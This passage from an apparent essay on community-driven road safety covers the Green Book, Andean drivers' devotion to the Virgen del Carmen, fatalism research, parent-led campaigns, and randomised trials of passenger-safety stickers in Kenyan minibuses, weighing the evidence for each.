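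The hotels that refused her did not have to change anything. In Bovens's terms, their owners were accountable to nobody for it, because no forum could question them and they faced no consequences. Green's firm could penalise a hotel only by removing its entry, which could hurt only owners who wanted Black customers. A hotel that turned every Black guest away was never in the guide. A traveller who wrote to Green about a hostile hotel could warn other travellers, whereas a driver's complaint to NHTSA today can lead to a recall.

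Green understood this limit. In his introduction, he looked forward to the day when equal opportunities and privileges for Black Americans would make the guide unnecessary: "It will be a great day for us to suspend this publication".

Coping and removing are arguably less separate than this suggests, because people organised for one purpose can use the same contacts for another. The National Museum of American History (2022) says that the guide, though never explicitly political, described the economic infrastructure of the Black freedom struggle. The guide helped keep Black-owned businesses going by sending them customers, and some of these businesses gave people a place to meet and organise. Women ran most of the 1,400 or more tourist homes that the guide listed over the years, and according to the Park Service these homes were good places to build the social networks on which civil-rights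 organisers relied. Hair salons received literature from the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) for clients who did not want it delivered to their homes, and some salon workers drove clients to the polls.

The statistical evidence for this reply is weaker. Cook and colleagues found that counties with more NAACP chapters in 1941 also had more listings per Black resident. This correlation has at least three possible explanations. Welcoming businesses may have helped chapters form, chapters may have pressed businesses to serve Black customers, or both may have done well where Black residents had more money and education, since listings were also more common in those places. The accounts of salons and tourist homes make the first explanation plausible, but the correlation is also consistent with the other two.

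The guide became more political over time. Green mostly avoided the subject of integration, which a rival guide, Travelguide, openly promoted. But in the 1961 edition, published the year after he died, assistant editor Novera Dashiell praised the young people holding sit-ins at segregated businesses. The 1963–64 edition summarised each state's civil-rights laws and the penalties for breaking them, so readers could learn where they had a right to be served. This is closer to accountability than a list of friendly hotels, though it depended on laws that the guide's publishers could not enforce.

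### After the Civil Rights Act

Congress first banned racial discrimination in hotels and other public accommodations in 1875. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 1883, ruling that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection gave Congress no authority over private firms. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 restored the ban, this time relying on Congress's power to regulate commerce between states. An Atlanta motel immediately challenged the Act, but the Court upheld it, citing testimony to Congress about the burden that segregation placed on interstate commerce. The testimony, based on research by the economist Andrew Brimmer, described difficulties that travellers had been warning one another about for decades.

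Only one more edition of the Green Book appeared, for 1966–67. It had 99 pages and covered the whole country and some foreign cities, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the Green Book Helped African-American Tourists Navigate a Segregated Nation*. It described the Act as "a new bill of rights for everyone". Some owners defied the law and enforcement was slow, but travellers now had a legal claim against a hotel that refused them.

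Many of the businesses in the guide did badly afterwards. Integration gave their customers more choice, and new hotels beside the interstate highways were easier to reach than Black-owned lodgings in out-of-the-way places. The Park Service estimates that at least half of the Black-owned businesses in the guide closed within ten years.

The listed businesses' location had already put them at risk. In the 1930s a federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, graded city neighbourhoods by how risky it thought lending there would be. It explicitly took residents' race into account and coloured the lowest-graded neighbourhoods red on its maps. Jones and colleagues matched these maps with the addresses in the guide. In their summary they report that nearly 70 per cent of the listed businesses in mapped cities stood in redlined districts, but in the main text they give 63 per cent. Between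 1939 and 1955, the highest-graded neighbourhoods of all those cities together never had more than eight listed businesses.

Many of the same districts underwent urban renewal, a programme begun in 1949 under which cities used federal money to buy and clear run-down areas and sell the land to developers. Jones and colleagues compared cities with and without such projects, before and after the work began. A project was associated with an average of about four fewer listed businesses citywide, which suggests that many owners closed down instead of moving to another neighbourhood. Restaurants, barbers and beauty salons accounted for most of the loss, while hotels showed little change. The figure for barbers and salons is less reliable because the guide dropped most of them in 1956, whether or not they were still in business. When the economists counted only hotels and restaurants, they found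 a similar but smaller effect.

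## The Pan-American Highway and the drivers' patron saint, 1920s to today

Becerra Sandoval and Jing take their other two historical examples from Latin America: the Pan-American Highway and the Virgen del Carmen (Our Lady of Mount Carmel), the patron saint of transport workers. They use both, like the Green Book, to illustrate bottom-up ways of knowing and practising safety. Governments and engineers planned the highway, so anything bottom-up about it must lie mainly in how people have travelled on it. The Green Book helped motorists choose where to stop, but bus and lorry drivers in the Andes often have less choice because there may be only one road over the mountain.

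### Whose road it was

The idea of the highway came from a conference of American states in Santiago, Chile, in 1923. A highway conference in Buenos Aires declared the project urgent in 1925, and one in Havana approved it in 1928, according to the encyclopedia entry *Pan–American Highway*. The American car industry was enthusiastic. In 1929 the secretary of the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which had taken over accident statistics in the United States, promised opportunities for everyone "in the wake of the southward-questing flivver" (a cheap car). PIARC (2012), the world road association, adds that South American countries were already planning roads where railways were sparse, and that their engineers hoped to learn American construction methods.

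Historians differ on how large a role the United States played in the highway. Eric Rutkow told the University of Central Florida that connecting North and South America was U.S. policy for a century, sometimes openly and sometimes through private actors. Rosa Ficek gives Latin Americans a larger role. In Dumbarton Oaks' *One Highway, Many Americas*, she notes that South Americans led the way in long-distance road trips before construction began. Her article *Imperial routes, national networks and regional projects in the Pan-American Highway, 1884–1977* argues that Latin American nationalist and regionalist projects shaped the road alongside U.S. ambitions.

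The Second World War brought substantial funding, because the United States wanted a land route to the Panama Canal. In December 1941 Congress authorised $20 million for the Central American stretch, on condition that the countries along it paid at least a third of the cost. The United States was the dominant partner there, and PIARC judges that politics mattered more than technology. The road still has a gap of 87 kilometres in the jungle of Panama. PIARC lists the highway's goals as better transport, trade and tourism, the spread of American know-how and unity between the countries, but does not include protecting the people who would use the road.

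### Why the danger changes at the border

The highway is a chain of national roads under one name. Each government decides how to build, repair and police its own part, so the road surface, barriers and enforcement can change at a border.

National death rates give a rough idea of the differences. *The influence of fatalistic beliefs and risk perceptions on road safety attitudes* (McIlroy, Mont'Alvão and colleagues, 2022) cites figures that the World Health Organization published in 2018. Ecuador had 21.3 road deaths per 100,000 people a year and Brazil 19.7, compared with 15.6 across the Americas. These rates cover every road in each country. They also count deaths per resident rather than per mile driven, so a country where few people drive could have a modest rate and very dangerous roads.

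Road assessments come closer to measuring the danger of a particular stretch. The International Road Assessment Programme, a charity, rates each stretch from one to five stars based on its physical features, regardless of how skilled the drivers are. It gives separate ratings for car occupants, motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians. On a two-lane mountain road with a steep drop on one side and no pavement through the villages, adding a barrier along the drop would improve the rating for car occupants but not for pedestrians.

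In Ecuador, which the highway crosses from north to south, most roads get the lowest ratings. McIlroy and colleagues also report that the country invests little in road safety and that its collision rates are rising. The Safe System approach would require the authorities to change such roads, but some drivers have to use them before that happens.

### How a sailors' saint came to protect drivers

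The Virgin's connection with travel began at sea. Catholics have long called Mary the star of the sea. The theologian Roberto Solarte (2004), in *Voces y silencios*, explains that this name arose by mistake, when later versions changed Saint Jerome's *stilla maris*, a drop of the sea, to *stella maris*, a star. In colonial Cartagena, sailors used the hilltop shrines to Mary as beacons, and crews who had escaped shipwreck climbed the hill of La Popa to give thanks. The shrine there honoured Mary as the Virgen de la Candelaria, not as the Virgen del Carmen. The Spanish king authorised a feast for the Virgen del Carmen in Cartagena in 1643, and devotion to her later replaced devotion to the Virgen del Rosario, whose image Spanish warships had carried on their flags.

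Her feast falls on 16 July. According to tradition, she appeared on that day in 1251 to Simon Stock, a member of the Carmelite order, and gave him a scapular. Today a scapular is usually two small pieces of cloth on a cord, which believers wear around the neck for protection.

By about 1942, Jesuit missionaries along the Magdalena, Colombia's main river, found that the Virgen del Carmen was already the patron of labourers, drivers, soldiers and sailors. The most likely explanation is that people who moved goods by water passed their saint on to those who moved them by road, but Solarte does not document this. She is also still the patron of sailors, the police and the armed forces, according to Enlace Latino NC's *Virgen del Carmen*.

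Colombian truckers were organising in the same period. Rodríguez Cárdenas (2016) studies how the state came to favour roads over railways between 1920 and 1950, and how a truckers' association emerged. Truckers, whose work was new and dangerous, may well have wanted a shared patron. The timing fits, but it does not show that the association helped choose the drivers' patron saint.

### What drivers do on 16 July

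Colombia's main cities hold processions and masses for the feast (El Universal, *Día de la Virgen del Carmen en Colombia*, 2026). Drivers decorate taxis, lorries and buses with ribbons, balloons and pictures of the Virgin, then parade through town sounding their horns. In Villavicencio, according to the tourism fund Fontur, they set out from the cathedral and follow the road towards Bogotá. Priests commonly bless the vehicles. More than 60 vehicles joined the Medellín parade in 2026 (Noreña, *¡Con flores y fe! Más de 60 vehículos recorrieron Medellín*, 2026). Three days later a caravan toured the main roads of Bucaramanga (Ardila, *Caravana de la Virgen del Carmen recorre este domingo las principales vías*, 2026).

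Drivers' own role in organising the celebration varies from place to place. In Barrancabermeja, a port on the Magdalena, transport workers hold their own processions, the bishop said in an interview quoted by Solarte. If a parish priest refuses to organise the general feast because he thinks it superstitious, people organise it without him. In Medellín, the city's bus terminals put on the 2016 parade. Their coordinator told El Palpitar (2016) that this seemed important because they had two terminals. Transport companies celebrated alongside drivers there in 2026. Employers who pay for flowers and a mass may sincerely want to honour their drivers, but they also spend much less than they would on new brakes.

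García Rico's ethnographic study *Usos y prácticas asociados a la virgen del Carmen* examines devotion to the saint on a single Medellín bus route, the 250-A. It finds breaks as well as continuities between how worshippers, transport workers and the Church understood her. It also treats her images as both commercial and religious objects.

The parades bring drivers together, which is probably their best-documented function apart from being a way to ask for protection. The drivers usually work alone and often compete for passengers, but once a year they meet and take over the main road as a group.

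There is less evidence that they use the feast to make claims on the state. *Alcaldesa de Valera celebró junto a trabajadores del terminal*, in Diario de Los Andes, describes how the mayor of Valera, Venezuela, joined transport workers for the feast and used the visit to open repairs to their bus terminal. The feast let the workers meet the person responsible for the building and gave the mayor a friendly crowd, but nothing in the account suggests that the workers had demanded the repairs or could have penalised her for not making them.

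The Colombian state has adopted the date too. Congreso de Colombia's *Ley 1103 de 2006* (2006) made 16 July the National Day of the Driver, without mentioning the Virgin. The law honours drivers' work and is meant to promote their training in road safety and respect for pedestrians. It makes the government responsible for permanent education campaigns but sets no penalty for failing to run them. It does not cover working hours, pay or the condition of the roads.

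Roadside shrines are common in Colombia. A shrine or cross where someone died lets a family mourn in public. It may also warn strangers about a bend that the authorities have not marked, much as a reader's letter to Victor Green could warn the next traveller about a hotel. But some shrines may stand where a driver gave thanks or where there was room to pull over. Someone would have to compare a map of the shrines with crash records to find out how many mark dangerous places, and check whether drivers slow down at them.

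### Whether belief makes drivers take risks

Safety researchers have long worried that people who believe accidents are up to fate or heaven will take less care. This worry resembles Peltzman's argument about seat belts, and it is an obvious objection to treating feeling safe as a kind of safety.

The psychologist Dongo Rémi Kouabenan did much of the early work, in Côte d'Ivoire. Kouabenan (1998), in *Beliefs and the Perception of Risks and Accidents*, argued that culture and beliefs influence how people explain accidents. This affects prevention, because a driver who blames fate for a crash has little reason to check the brakes. Kouabenan (2002), in *Occupation, driving experience, and risk and accident perception*, compared 553 people with different jobs, driving experience and accident histories. All groups overestimated the threat of a road accident and tended to defend their own role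 in preventing accidents by blaming outside causes. Experienced drivers were among those who took more risks and blamed outside causes more. Some of this may be excuse-making, since a driver who takes risks has good reason to blame something else afterwards.

Later studies of people who drive for a living found a similar pattern. In Ghana, licensed minibus drivers with fatalistic beliefs drove more riskily, according to The Conversation's *How fatalistic beliefs influence risky driving in Ghana*. The statistical model in *Risky driving behaviour in urban Ghana* (Teye-Kwadjo, 2019) suggests that fatalistic drivers do more risky driving because they are more tolerant of it. Fofana (2026) interviewed and observed road users in Mali and also found that fatalistic drivers drove less safely. Drivers who felt strongly in control of the risks also drove less safely, because they thought the danger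 was low, so teaching drivers that everything depends on them could backfire.

The most detailed figures from Latin America come from McIlroy and colleagues, who surveyed 1,624 people in Brazil and 808 in Ecuador. Respondents rated 30 statements about fate, luck, God and personal control, and 13 about risky behaviour, such as that a good driver may go a little faster. They also estimated the likelihood of various road injuries. The researchers then estimated how strongly each belief was associated with dangerous attitudes, controlling for the other beliefs, age, gender and hours of travel. Each number below is the difference in attitude, in standard deviations, associated with holding a belief one standard deviation more strongly. By the usual convention, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 a medium one.

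| Belief | Example of a statement | Brazil | Ecuador |
|---|---|---|---|
| General fatalism | "If bad things happen, it is because they were meant to happen" | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Luck | "When I get what I want, it's usually because I am lucky" | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Helplessness | "I feel that nothing I can do will change things" | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Lack of personal control | Disagreeing that "My life is determined by my own actions" | 0.06 | 0.04 |
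| Divine control | "Everything that happens is part of God's plan" | 0.02 | −0.07 |

Neither figure for divine control is statistically distinguishable from zero. Belief in divine control also had a faint indirect effect in the other direction, because people who held it saw slightly more risk on the road, and people who saw more risk had slightly safer attitudes. Multiplying the two steps gives the size of this effect, which in Brazil is 0.06 × 0.08, or about 0.005.

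McIlroy and colleagues connect this with their earlier finding that belief in divine control was associated with safer attitudes in Kenya and Bangladesh but more dangerous ones in Thailand and Vietnam. They suggest that this belief protects people in strongly religious countries. An effect of 0.005 is very weak support for that, and they cite a study from Pakistan, also a very religious country, that found the opposite. Their survey does show that believing in God's plan is different from believing in luck, and that only belief in luck was clearly associated with dangerous attitudes.

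All these studies have serious limits. McIlroy and colleagues measured attitudes, not driving, and their respondents were members of the public with more education than average. Boua, Kouabenan and Belhaj (2024), in *Fatalistic Beliefs, Naive Causal Explanations of Accidents and Road Safety Behaviors*, had 1,017 Moroccan drivers report their beliefs, their explanations of accidents and their own driving in the same questionnaire. Drivers who are frank about one bad habit may be frank about others, which could by itself create a correlation. Personality may also play a part. *Influence of personality and fatalistic belief on taxi driver behaviour* surveyed a convenience sample of 203 South African taxi drivers and found that agreeableness was associated with better driving.

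The causation could also run the other way. Teye-Kwadjo suggested that thinking hard about traffic risks may make people less fatalistic.

### Fatalism as a sober view of the road

Fatalism may instead be a reasonable response to conditions that drivers cannot change. A minibus driver does not choose the width of the road and may not choose his hours or the state of his tyres. If he agrees that he has little control over what happens to him, he may be right. In interviews and group discussions, thirteen minibus drivers in eastern Ghana blamed dangerous driving on poor working conditions, bad roads, worn vehicles and missing signs. McIlroy and colleagues themselves remark that attitudes and behaviour are arguably symptoms of the wider sociotechnical system, in which case a campaign against fatalism would not address the cause.

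Their own data create a problem for this reading. In both countries, people who scored higher on general fatalism or helplessness rated serious crashes as less likely than other people did. If they were simply realistic about dangerous roads, they should have rated them as more likely. They may well play down a danger they can't avoid, but then they aren't being realistic about the road. And even a driver who is right about the road still controls his speed and whether he drinks.

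Researchers could test the two readings by following the same drivers before and after a government rebuilds their road or an employer shortens their shifts. If the drivers became less fatalistic, their fatalism would look like a response to conditions. If they stayed as fatalistic and kept taking the same risks, Kouabenan's concern would look better founded.

None of these surveys measured devotion to the Virgen del Carmen, so the high scores for fatalism shouldn't be taken as a judgment on it. A driver who asks her for protection presumably thinks the outcome is still open. Celebrating her feast may be a more immediate danger than believing in her. Jesuits on the Magdalena were already complaining in the 1940s about the drinking that went with the feast. Semana's *Barranquilla se prepara para el Día de la Virgen del Carmen* (2026) reported that the city's authorities appealed to the public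 in July 2026 to avoid tragedies on the day.

Some of the people in Solarte's article who had fled Colombia's armed conflict credited the Virgin with their escape. One of them said the family had managed since then thanks to "the Virgen del Carmen and ourselves".

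## Campaigns and trials in which communities set out to cut road deaths, 1970s–2010s

In the 1970s and 1980s, bereaved parents in the Netherlands and the United States campaigned to change the streets and the law. Petitioners in Cincinnati had tried this in 1923 and lost, but the two later campaigns won much of what they asked for. It is hard to say how many lives they saved, because there was no similar country without the campaign to compare with. Kenya offers better evidence because two economists ran a passenger campaign there as an experiment, in an industry that the government had put under strict safety rules four years earlier.

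### Two campaigns by bereaved parents

About 3,200 people a year died on Dutch roads at the start of the 1970s, more than 400 of them children. In October 1971 a driver killed six-year-old Simone Langenhoff as she cycled to school. Her father Vic, a journalist, wrote an article for the newspaper De Tijd in September 1972 calling on other parents to form a pressure group. The group took its name from the article's headline, "Stop de kindermoord" ("Stop the child murder"). Members occupied dangerous spots, closed streets for a day so that children could play in them, and cycled to the prime minister's house to sing to him about safer streets. The government later subsidised the group, which also came to work on street design.

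The campaign promoted the *woonerf*, a residential street where pedestrians may use the full width and cars must keep to about walking pace. This restores something like the custom that American car makers and motoring clubs had overturned in the 1920s. Delft had the first such streets before the campaign began, and Dutch law recognised them in 1976. The national government also started paying for cycle routes, and from 1983 towns could create 30 km/h zones.

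By 2010 the number of children killed in a year had fallen to 14. The timing doesn't fit well with the credit that popular histories often give the campaign. Total deaths had already dropped to about 2,300 by 1975, when few towns had rebuilt much. In 1974 and 1975 the country brought in lower speed limits outside towns, a legal limit for alcohol, and compulsory moped helmets and seat belts. The oil crisis had also made petrol expensive. West Germany and France had their worst years at about the same time and then improved too.

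The protests may have made it easier for ministers to pass these rules, though this can't be confirmed from death counts. The campaign more likely contributed to the later decline in deaths, once slow streets and cycle paths had become common. Child deaths can also fall because frightened parents keep children indoors, as probably happened in many countries. That explanation is weaker for the Netherlands, where many children kept cycling to school.

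Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) in California in 1980, after a driver with earlier drink-driving convictions, out on bail for another offence, killed her 13-year-old daughter Cari that May. Parents elsewhere soon set up chapters. They lobbied for stricter laws, and volunteers sat through drink-driving cases and recorded the outcomes to see how courts applied the existing ones. David Shinar studied this practice in Maine in 1992 and found more convictions and stiffer sentences in the cases that volunteers attended. The volunteers had no legal power over judges or prosecutors, but they could publicise what they saw, and in Bovens's account of accountability, publicity can be a sufficient consequence.

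MADD's best-known victory was a 1984 federal law that withheld some highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. Every state had complied by 1988. According to NHTSA, about 21,000 people died in 1982 in crashes involving a driver over today's usual alcohol limit, nearly half of all road deaths. In 2011 the number was just under 10,000, about 30 per cent of road deaths.

MADD cannot take credit for all of this. Another victims' group, Remove Intoxicated Drivers, had started in New York State in 1978, and several states had raised their drinking age before MADD existed. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Elina Tetelbaum argued in 2009 that any national benefit of the higher age came from states that had raised it before federal pressure to do so, and that even in those states the benefit soon faded. Other researchers have found larger benefits. If Miron and Tetelbaum are right,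 MADD's most visible success did less than its supporters believe. MADD's larger effect may have been to make drunk driving shameful, much as the word "jaywalker" once made it shameful to cross the street. But a change in attitudes spreads across the whole country at once, so researchers have no unaffected states for comparison.

MADD and the Dutch parents' campaign both drew their force from parents' grief, as have more recent campaigns by parents over AI chatbots. MADD wanted courts to punish dangerous individuals, while the Dutch parents wanted streets where an ordinary driver's mistake would not kill a child. Loader's objection to blaming road deaths on a few bad drivers therefore applies more to MADD, though it is least persuasive for drink-driving, because a minority of drivers does cause a large share of the deaths.

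### Safe Communities

The World Health Organization's Safe Communities programme tried to turn local safety work into a method any town could adopt. It grew out of Swedish projects of the 1970s and 1980s, and the Swedish town of Lidköping became the first official Safe Community in 1989. Residents, officials and health workers in a member town form a group, use local injury records to find the main hazards, and decide together what to do about them. Traffic is usually only one of these hazards, alongside falls, burns and drowning.

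In 2009, Anneliese Spinks and colleagues published a Cochrane systematic review of the World Health Organization's Safe Communities model. About 150 communities had been designated by then, but the reviewers found usable evaluations of only 21, all in Austria, Norway, Sweden, Australia and New Zealand. Injuries fell in some of these communities after they joined but not in others, with no consistent pattern. The membership criteria were so general that two towns could meet them with quite different programmes, and few towns had documented what they did. When injuries did not fall, the reviewers could not tell whether the model had failed or the town had barely applied it.

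Towns also choose to join, and a town keen enough to apply might have improved anyway. If it applied after an unusually bad year, the next year would probably look better whatever it did. The review leaves open whether Safe Communities work, which is disappointing after 20 years.

### Kenya's rules of 2004

A matatu is a privately run Kenyan minibus, usually with 14 seats. Adego, Demeke and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that minibuses make up 10 per cent of Kenya's motor vehicles and are responsible for 70 per cent of its accidents. James Habyarimana and William Jack, economists at Georgetown University who have studied matatus since 2007, explain in *Heckle and Chide* (2009) why drivers have little financial reason to be careful. The owner pays a fixed daily wage, but in practice the driver keeps any extra fares, so he earns more if he reaches the next passenger before another matatu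 does. The owner cannot see how he drives, and an insurer covers injuries to others. Passengers cannot get their money back once they are on board, and there are so many matatus that a careful driver can hardly build a reputation.

In February 2004 the transport minister, John Michuki, imposed new rules on the industry. Every matatu needed seat belts and a speed governor that cut the engine above 80 kilometres an hour, much like the device Cincinnati's voters had rejected. It could carry no more than 13 passengers and had to keep to a registered route. Drivers and conductors had to hold a certificate of good conduct. The equipment and inspections cost about $750 per vehicle.

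The rules seemed to work. One Kenyan study reported about 40 per cent fewer accidents in the first six months than in the same months of 2003, and another reported a fall of about 20 per cent over the year. Habyarimana and Jack (2016), in *State versus Consumer Regulation*, checked this against the records of a large insurer for the two years before and after the rules began. They used private cars, to which the rules did not apply, to estimate what would have happened to matatus anyway. The claim rate for matatus went from 0.016 to 0.013, while the rate for private cars stayed at 0.001:

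(0.013 − 0.016) − (0.001 − 0.001) = −0.003

The standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved this estimate, was 0.004. The only clear monthly drop in claims came in February 2004. Owners took many matatus off the road that month to have the equipment fitted, fares rose sharply, and thousands of people walked miles to work. Habyarimana and Jack had no mileage data, but they think claims fell mainly because fewer matatus were running. They conclude that the rules had little if any effect on safety.

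The insurance data do not show whether the rules worked. The 95 per cent confidence interval around the estimate of −0.003 runs from about −0.011 to 0.005. Compared with the original rate of 0.016, that is anything from a fall of two-thirds to a rise of almost a third. The estimate itself is a fall of nearly a fifth, close to one of the official figures. Private cars are also an imperfect comparison, as the economists acknowledge. If safer matatus hit fewer cars, car owners will claim less as well, and the calculation will miss part of the benefit.

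The rules probably did less than the minister hoped. Some drivers installed a second device, known as a "speed governor governor", to switch the speed governor on and off while driving. Police at roadblocks stopped matatus regardless of their speed and demanded bribes, and each new rule gave them another offence to allege. A driver who must pay a bribe whether he speeds or not has less reason to slow down. A speed governor can pass engineering tests and still do little on a road policed like this, which is the sort of failure that systems safety looks for.

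### The stickers of 2008

If passengers enforced a rule themselves, corrupt police could not take bribes over it. Passengers often stay silent when a driver is reckless, though, each hoping that somebody else will complain. Everyone benefits if the driver slows down, but only the person who speaks up risks embarrassment or an argument.

Habyarimana and Jack modelled this as a game between two passengers. Suppose, for illustration, that each gains 1 if one of them complains and 3 if both do, but anyone who complains loses 1.5. A passenger who complains alone gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so silence is better if the other stays silent. If the other complains, joining in gives 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, compared with 1 for keeping quiet. Two silent passengers will therefore stay silent, although both would be better off complaining together. If the loss from complaining falls to 0.5, each does better by complaining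 whatever the other does. A sticker that makes complaining seem normal might reduce the loss in this way.

The economists asked passengers which of several designs would get them to speak up. Passengers favoured plain text and gruesome pictures of injuries over gentler images. The final set had five stickers, with messages in English and Kiswahili such as "Don't just sit there! Stand up! Speak up!" Fieldworkers stuck them above the windows, where passengers but not the driver could see them. The team approached 24 matatu cooperatives, 21 of which agreed to take part, and each driver signed a consent form.

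The trial included 2,276 long-distance matatus. Only those whose number plates ended in an odd digit were to get stickers. The last digit has nothing to do with how somebody drives, so the two groups should have been alike except for the stickers.

Contrary to the plan, about 16 per cent of the odd-numbered matatus took no stickers, and about 16 per cent of the even-numbered ones ended up with some. Habyarimana and Jack still used an intention-to-treat comparison, comparing all the odd plates with all the even ones, whether or not the vehicles had stickers. If they had compared vehicles with and without stickers, they might partly have been comparing careful drivers who accepted them with reckless ones who refused.

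Four insurers supplied the claims, and they did not know about the trial while it was running. The yearly claim rates per vehicle were as follows:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Even plates (no stickers) | 0.061 | 0.090 |
| Odd plates (stickers) | 0.071 | 0.050 |

The odd-numbered group started 0.010 higher, and claims in the even-numbered group rose by 0.029. Without stickers, the odd-numbered group should therefore have reached 0.061 + 0.010 + 0.029 = 0.100. Its rate was 0.050 lower, which is half the expected rate. Claims involving injury or death fell by about 60 per cent. The standard error for all claims was 0.016, so they could plausibly have fallen by anywhere from a fifth to four-fifths.

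More than half of this effect comes from the rise in claims among vehicles without stickers. The calculation assumes that claims among vehicles with stickers would have risen just as much without them. The result depends heavily on this assumption, which is reasonable because claims had been rising in both groups beforehand and were also rising for larger buses.

If the stickers worked, the intention-to-treat figure also understates their effect on the vehicles that carried them. The assignment changed whether a matatu had stickers in only about 68 per cent of cases (84 − 16), and 0.050 divided by 0.68 is about 0.074. Habyarimana and Jack's estimate is 0.073, which would mean that stickers prevented almost three-quarters of claims in those vehicles. It is hard to believe that five stickers could do this, and the economists later told GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, that they had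 worried the result was a fluke.

### Whether passengers spoke up

In a small pilot in 2007, drivers quickly removed the stickers. For the main trial, the economists added a weekly lottery for drivers in the sticker group only. A driver whose vehicle still had all five stickers when an inspector checked could win up to 5,000 shillings, about a week's wages. Some drivers may have thought the prize was for safe driving. The trial had no placebo group, with neutral stickers and the same lottery, to test for this.

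Habyarimana and Jack argue that the prize was too small to matter. The average chance of winning was about 0.003 a week, so a ticket was worth roughly 20 minutes' pay. Even a driver who was sure of winning would have had little reason to slow down, unless slowing down prevented accidents far more effectively than American data suggest. This argument is a good answer to the idea that drivers calculated their winnings, but it is weaker if a lottery and regular inspections simply reminded drivers that somebody was watching.

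Many of the stickers also disappeared. In a sample of 284 vehicles from both groups, the share with all five fell from 44 per cent at the start to 18 per cent eight months later.

There is little direct evidence that passengers complained more. Drivers in the sticker group were 2.7 percentage points more likely to report heckling in the past week but 2.7 points less likely to report it on their last trip, and chance could easily explain both differences. Interviews with 788 passengers were also inconclusive. Drivers whose vehicles still had stickers after eight months were about three times as likely to report heckling, but they may have differed in other ways from drivers who had removed them. Habyarimana and Jack named passenger heckling as a contributing factor in their 2009 working paper, but wrote in the journal version, *Heckle and Chide* (2011), that they were unable to identify the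 mechanism.

They have a possible explanation for the silence. A driver who knows his passengers are ready to complain may drive carefully enough that they never need to. But the theory fits both more heckling and unchanged heckling, so testing it would require measuring the driving itself rather than counting complaints.

### A larger trial with a placebo

Habyarimana and Jack did measure it in a second trial, which ran from 2011 to 2013 and included 11,737 matatus on both city and long-distance routes. Its name was Zusha!, Swahili for "protest" or "speak up". J-PAL's *Encouraging Behavioral Change to Improve Road Safety in Kenya* lists six groups:

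| Stickers | Matatus | In the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1,950 | Yes |
| Text and passengers scolding a driver | 1,998 | Yes |
| Text and injured people | 1,954 | Yes |
| Text and wrecked vehicles | 1,983 | Yes |
| Placebo: "Travel Well" | 1,759 | Yes |
| None | 2,093 | No |

The effect was half as large as before. Across the four groups with protest stickers, the yearly claim rate was 1.7 percentage points below the 6.86 per cent the economists would otherwise have expected, a fall of 25 per cent. For roughly 8,000 vehicles, that meant about 140 fewer accidents a year. They estimated that this saved 55 lives, but did not count deaths directly. Pictures of wrecks seemed to work best, with a fall of 2.8 points, while text alone had little effect.

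Claims also fell in the placebo group, which had neutral "Travel Well" stickers. GiveWell (2017) reports that this fall was nearly statistically significant and that Habyarimana and Jack could not rule out that the neutral stickers worked as well as the protest stickers. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the lottery, or from any reminder about safety.

Satellite tracking of 4,405 trips showed that matatus with protest stickers were about one kilometre an hour slower on average than those without, but their top speeds were not clearly lower. Passengers in matatus with stickers were no more likely to complain. About 17 per cent of passengers spoke to the driver, often about a breakdown or other interruption. GiveWell doubted that such a small change in speed could prevent a quarter of accidents.

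Its more detailed review, GiveWell's *Georgetown University Initiative on Innovation, Development, and Evaluation* (2018), raised a more serious problem. Before the trial began, the vehicles that would get protest stickers had a significantly higher accident rate than the others. If that was bad luck, their rate would probably have fallen anyway, and the calculation would have counted the drop as an effect of the stickers. The same problem arises when a Safe Community joins after a bad year.

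Habyarimana and Jack replied with data from earlier years, in which the same vehicles also had more accidents. They inferred that these vehicles were consistently riskier and, if anything, getting worse, so the true benefit might be larger than they had reported. The earlier data make bad luck in a single year less likely. But a lasting difference is also hard to explain, because random assignment of thousands of vehicles should have spread the risky ones evenly.

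The economists Habyarimana and Jack (2014) entered the trial, *Zusha! A randomized behavior change road safety intervention*, in a public registry that November, almost a year after it had ended, so the entry does not show whether they had decided in advance which results to report.

Together, the trials make it likely that the campaign prevented some accidents, but they do not establish that it halved them or that passengers' complaints caused the reduction. GiveWell reached a similar view, calling the evidence "reasonably strong" but assuming a much smaller effect than either trial had found.

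In an opinion piece, Habyarimana and Jack had described the stickers as a cheaper way to improve health than immunisation. GiveWell found arithmetical errors in the published calculations, which the economists promptly corrected. On the corrected figures, the stickers still seemed three or four times as cost-effective as giving poor families cash. After GiveWell lowered the estimate to account for the doubts about the trials, it judged the two roughly equal.

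### Stickers and rules together

The Kenyan comparison does not establish that passengers succeeded where the state had failed, and Habyarimana and Jack themselves ask readers to treat it as a case study. The rules applied to the whole country at once, in 2004, and the economists judged them from one insurer's records. The stickers came later, on a small scale, and were assigned at random.

The first trial tested what stickers add in vehicles that the law already covered, since practically every matatu in both groups had a speed governor when it began. Nobody knows what the stickers would have done without the law. Habyarimana and Jack note that stickers and regulation might strengthen each other, but they could not test this. The trial also relied on the state because its results came from insurers' claims files, and Kenyan law requires matatus to carry insurance.

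### Later trials

In 2014 the American aid agency USAID gave $3 million to continue the campaign in Kenya and test it in Tanzania, Uganda and Rwanda. The *Tanzania Study Protocol* planned for 3,598 buses. Police there filled in special forms rather than let the researchers see accident records directly, and GiveWell suspected that the police were leaving out minor accidents. The Ugandan trial was to cover about 6,000 buses. The Rwandan trial stalled while the researchers waited for government approval. GiveWell saw preliminary results from Tanzania and Uganda before its 2018 review and took them into account in its estimates, but did not publish an effect for either country.

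A passenger named Aguti told Global Press Journal why the stickers might not work well in Uganda. She found it hard to ask a bus driver to slow down "when everyone else seems to be OK with it". This is the same problem as in the economists' game, and the stickers had evidently not solved it for her.

Zambia's road agency had earlier put up stickers with a free telephone number. A passenger would call the agency, which would call the bus owner, who would call the driver while the passenger was still on the bus. *Impact of passenger engagement through road safety bus stickers* (Phiri, Prescott and colleagues, 2018) describes a planned trial of stickers that told passengers to speak to the driver directly. The trial was to include 2,110 minibuses and 300 large buses, with inspections by the agency instead of a lottery. A direct complaint is faster but reaches only the driver, whereas the telephone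 line gave the agency a record of complaints and a chance to question the owner.

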